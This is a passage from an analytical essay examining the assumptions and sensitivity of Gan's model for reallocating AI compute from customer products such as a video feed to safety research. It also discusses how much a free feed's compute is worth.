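The probabilities in Gan's model are assumptions. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range that starts at 25%. At 25%, the best rule that takes compute only from customers lowers the risk to about 14%, and the answer to who should give up compute stays the same. The ten points in the example with the feed are therefore what would follow if these assumptions were right, not an estimate of what closing Sora would have done.

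Gan also sets the productivity of safety research by judgment, so that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would cut the 75% to 40%. This makes safety research quite effective. If it were less than about a sixth as productive, slowing capability research would no longer add to the benefit of extra safety compute, because the additional months with dangerous models in use would outweigh what researchers learned in them.

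Anthropic's caution about how much compute safety needs suggests that the 21% could be too high. If nine-tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, instead of half, doubling safety's share of compute would speed learning up by only 4%. Researchers would then gain more from extra time than from extra chips, and Gan finds that capability research would be the better place to take compute from, however much compute customers could use. Automated research could raise the figure by making more of the learning depend on compute. If all of it did, still with square-root returns, the same doubling would speed learning up by 41%.

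Gan also assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. A 5% share contains eight times as many chips at the end of the takeoff period as at the start, but in the model researchers learn no more from it per month. This assumption fits a field limited by people's time better than one in which agents do most of the work. If more chips did speed up learning, there would be less reason to concentrate safety research at the start.

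A regulator might not need to settle how productive safety research is before setting the shares. Gan tested fixed allocations under 13 versions of the technology. In the ten versions where safety work didn't also advance capability, the chosen allocation at the main budget came within 0.15 percentage points of the best one on the same list. It did much worse when safety work also advanced capability, by up to 5.9 points when customers could use all the freed compute. Better evidence on how much safety research advances capability could be more useful than a better estimate of how productive it is.

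The model includes only one developer and represents a rival only as a 12-month limit on how late each capability may arrive. It also can't test the claim that consumer products pay for research, because compute in the model grows at the same rate whatever the developer sells.

### What a feed's compute is worth

Gan values all customer use alike, so a chip used to generate a funny clip counts as much as one used to help a doctor or fix a company's software. This assumption keeps the model simple, but it matters a great deal when the product is a video feed.

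Suppose each unit of the feed's compute is worth a fraction *v* of a unit used by other customers. If the feed uses five points and other customers use 40, closing it costs customers

1 − √(40 / (40 + 5*v*))

of the value they receive. This is 5.7% if the feed is worth as much as everything else, 3% if it is worth half as much and 0.6% if it is worth a tenth as much. If the chips go to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls by the same ten points in each case. The less a feed is worth, the better it becomes as a source of compute for safety.

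If the feed is worth nothing, the developer can close it and still ask other customers to give up 11.5% of the value they receive. Safety's share would then rise to 18.7% and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 53%, compared with 14.8% and 57.7% in Gan's example.

Valuing the feed less also changes who should give up compute. If the feed is worth little, taking compute from it loses less than taking it from capability research, even at a developer that uses 70% of its compute for research. But closing the feed frees only the compute it uses. Any further compute has to come from capability research or from the remaining customers, who value their compute more, and the choice between those two is much the same as before.

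Even in Sora's best month, purchases covered only about two cents of each dollar the app may have cost to run. Anthropic's customers paid about $1.67 per dollar of inference in 2025. Measured by what users paid, compute in Sora was worth roughly a hundredth as much as compute that served Anthropic's customers.

However, prices are a poor measure of what a free product is worth. People who enjoyed making clips for their friends with Sora got something from it without paying, as most ChatGPT users do. Few people would say that a student who learns algebra from a free chatbot gets nothing of value. But a regulator who ranked products by revenue would take compute from that student before taking it from an advertising agency.

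A feed could also do more harm than good, if it spreads convincing fakes or keeps people scrolling when they would rather stop. Closing it would then be worthwhile even if the chips sat idle afterward, so this reason for closing it doesn't depend on whether safety research is short of compute.
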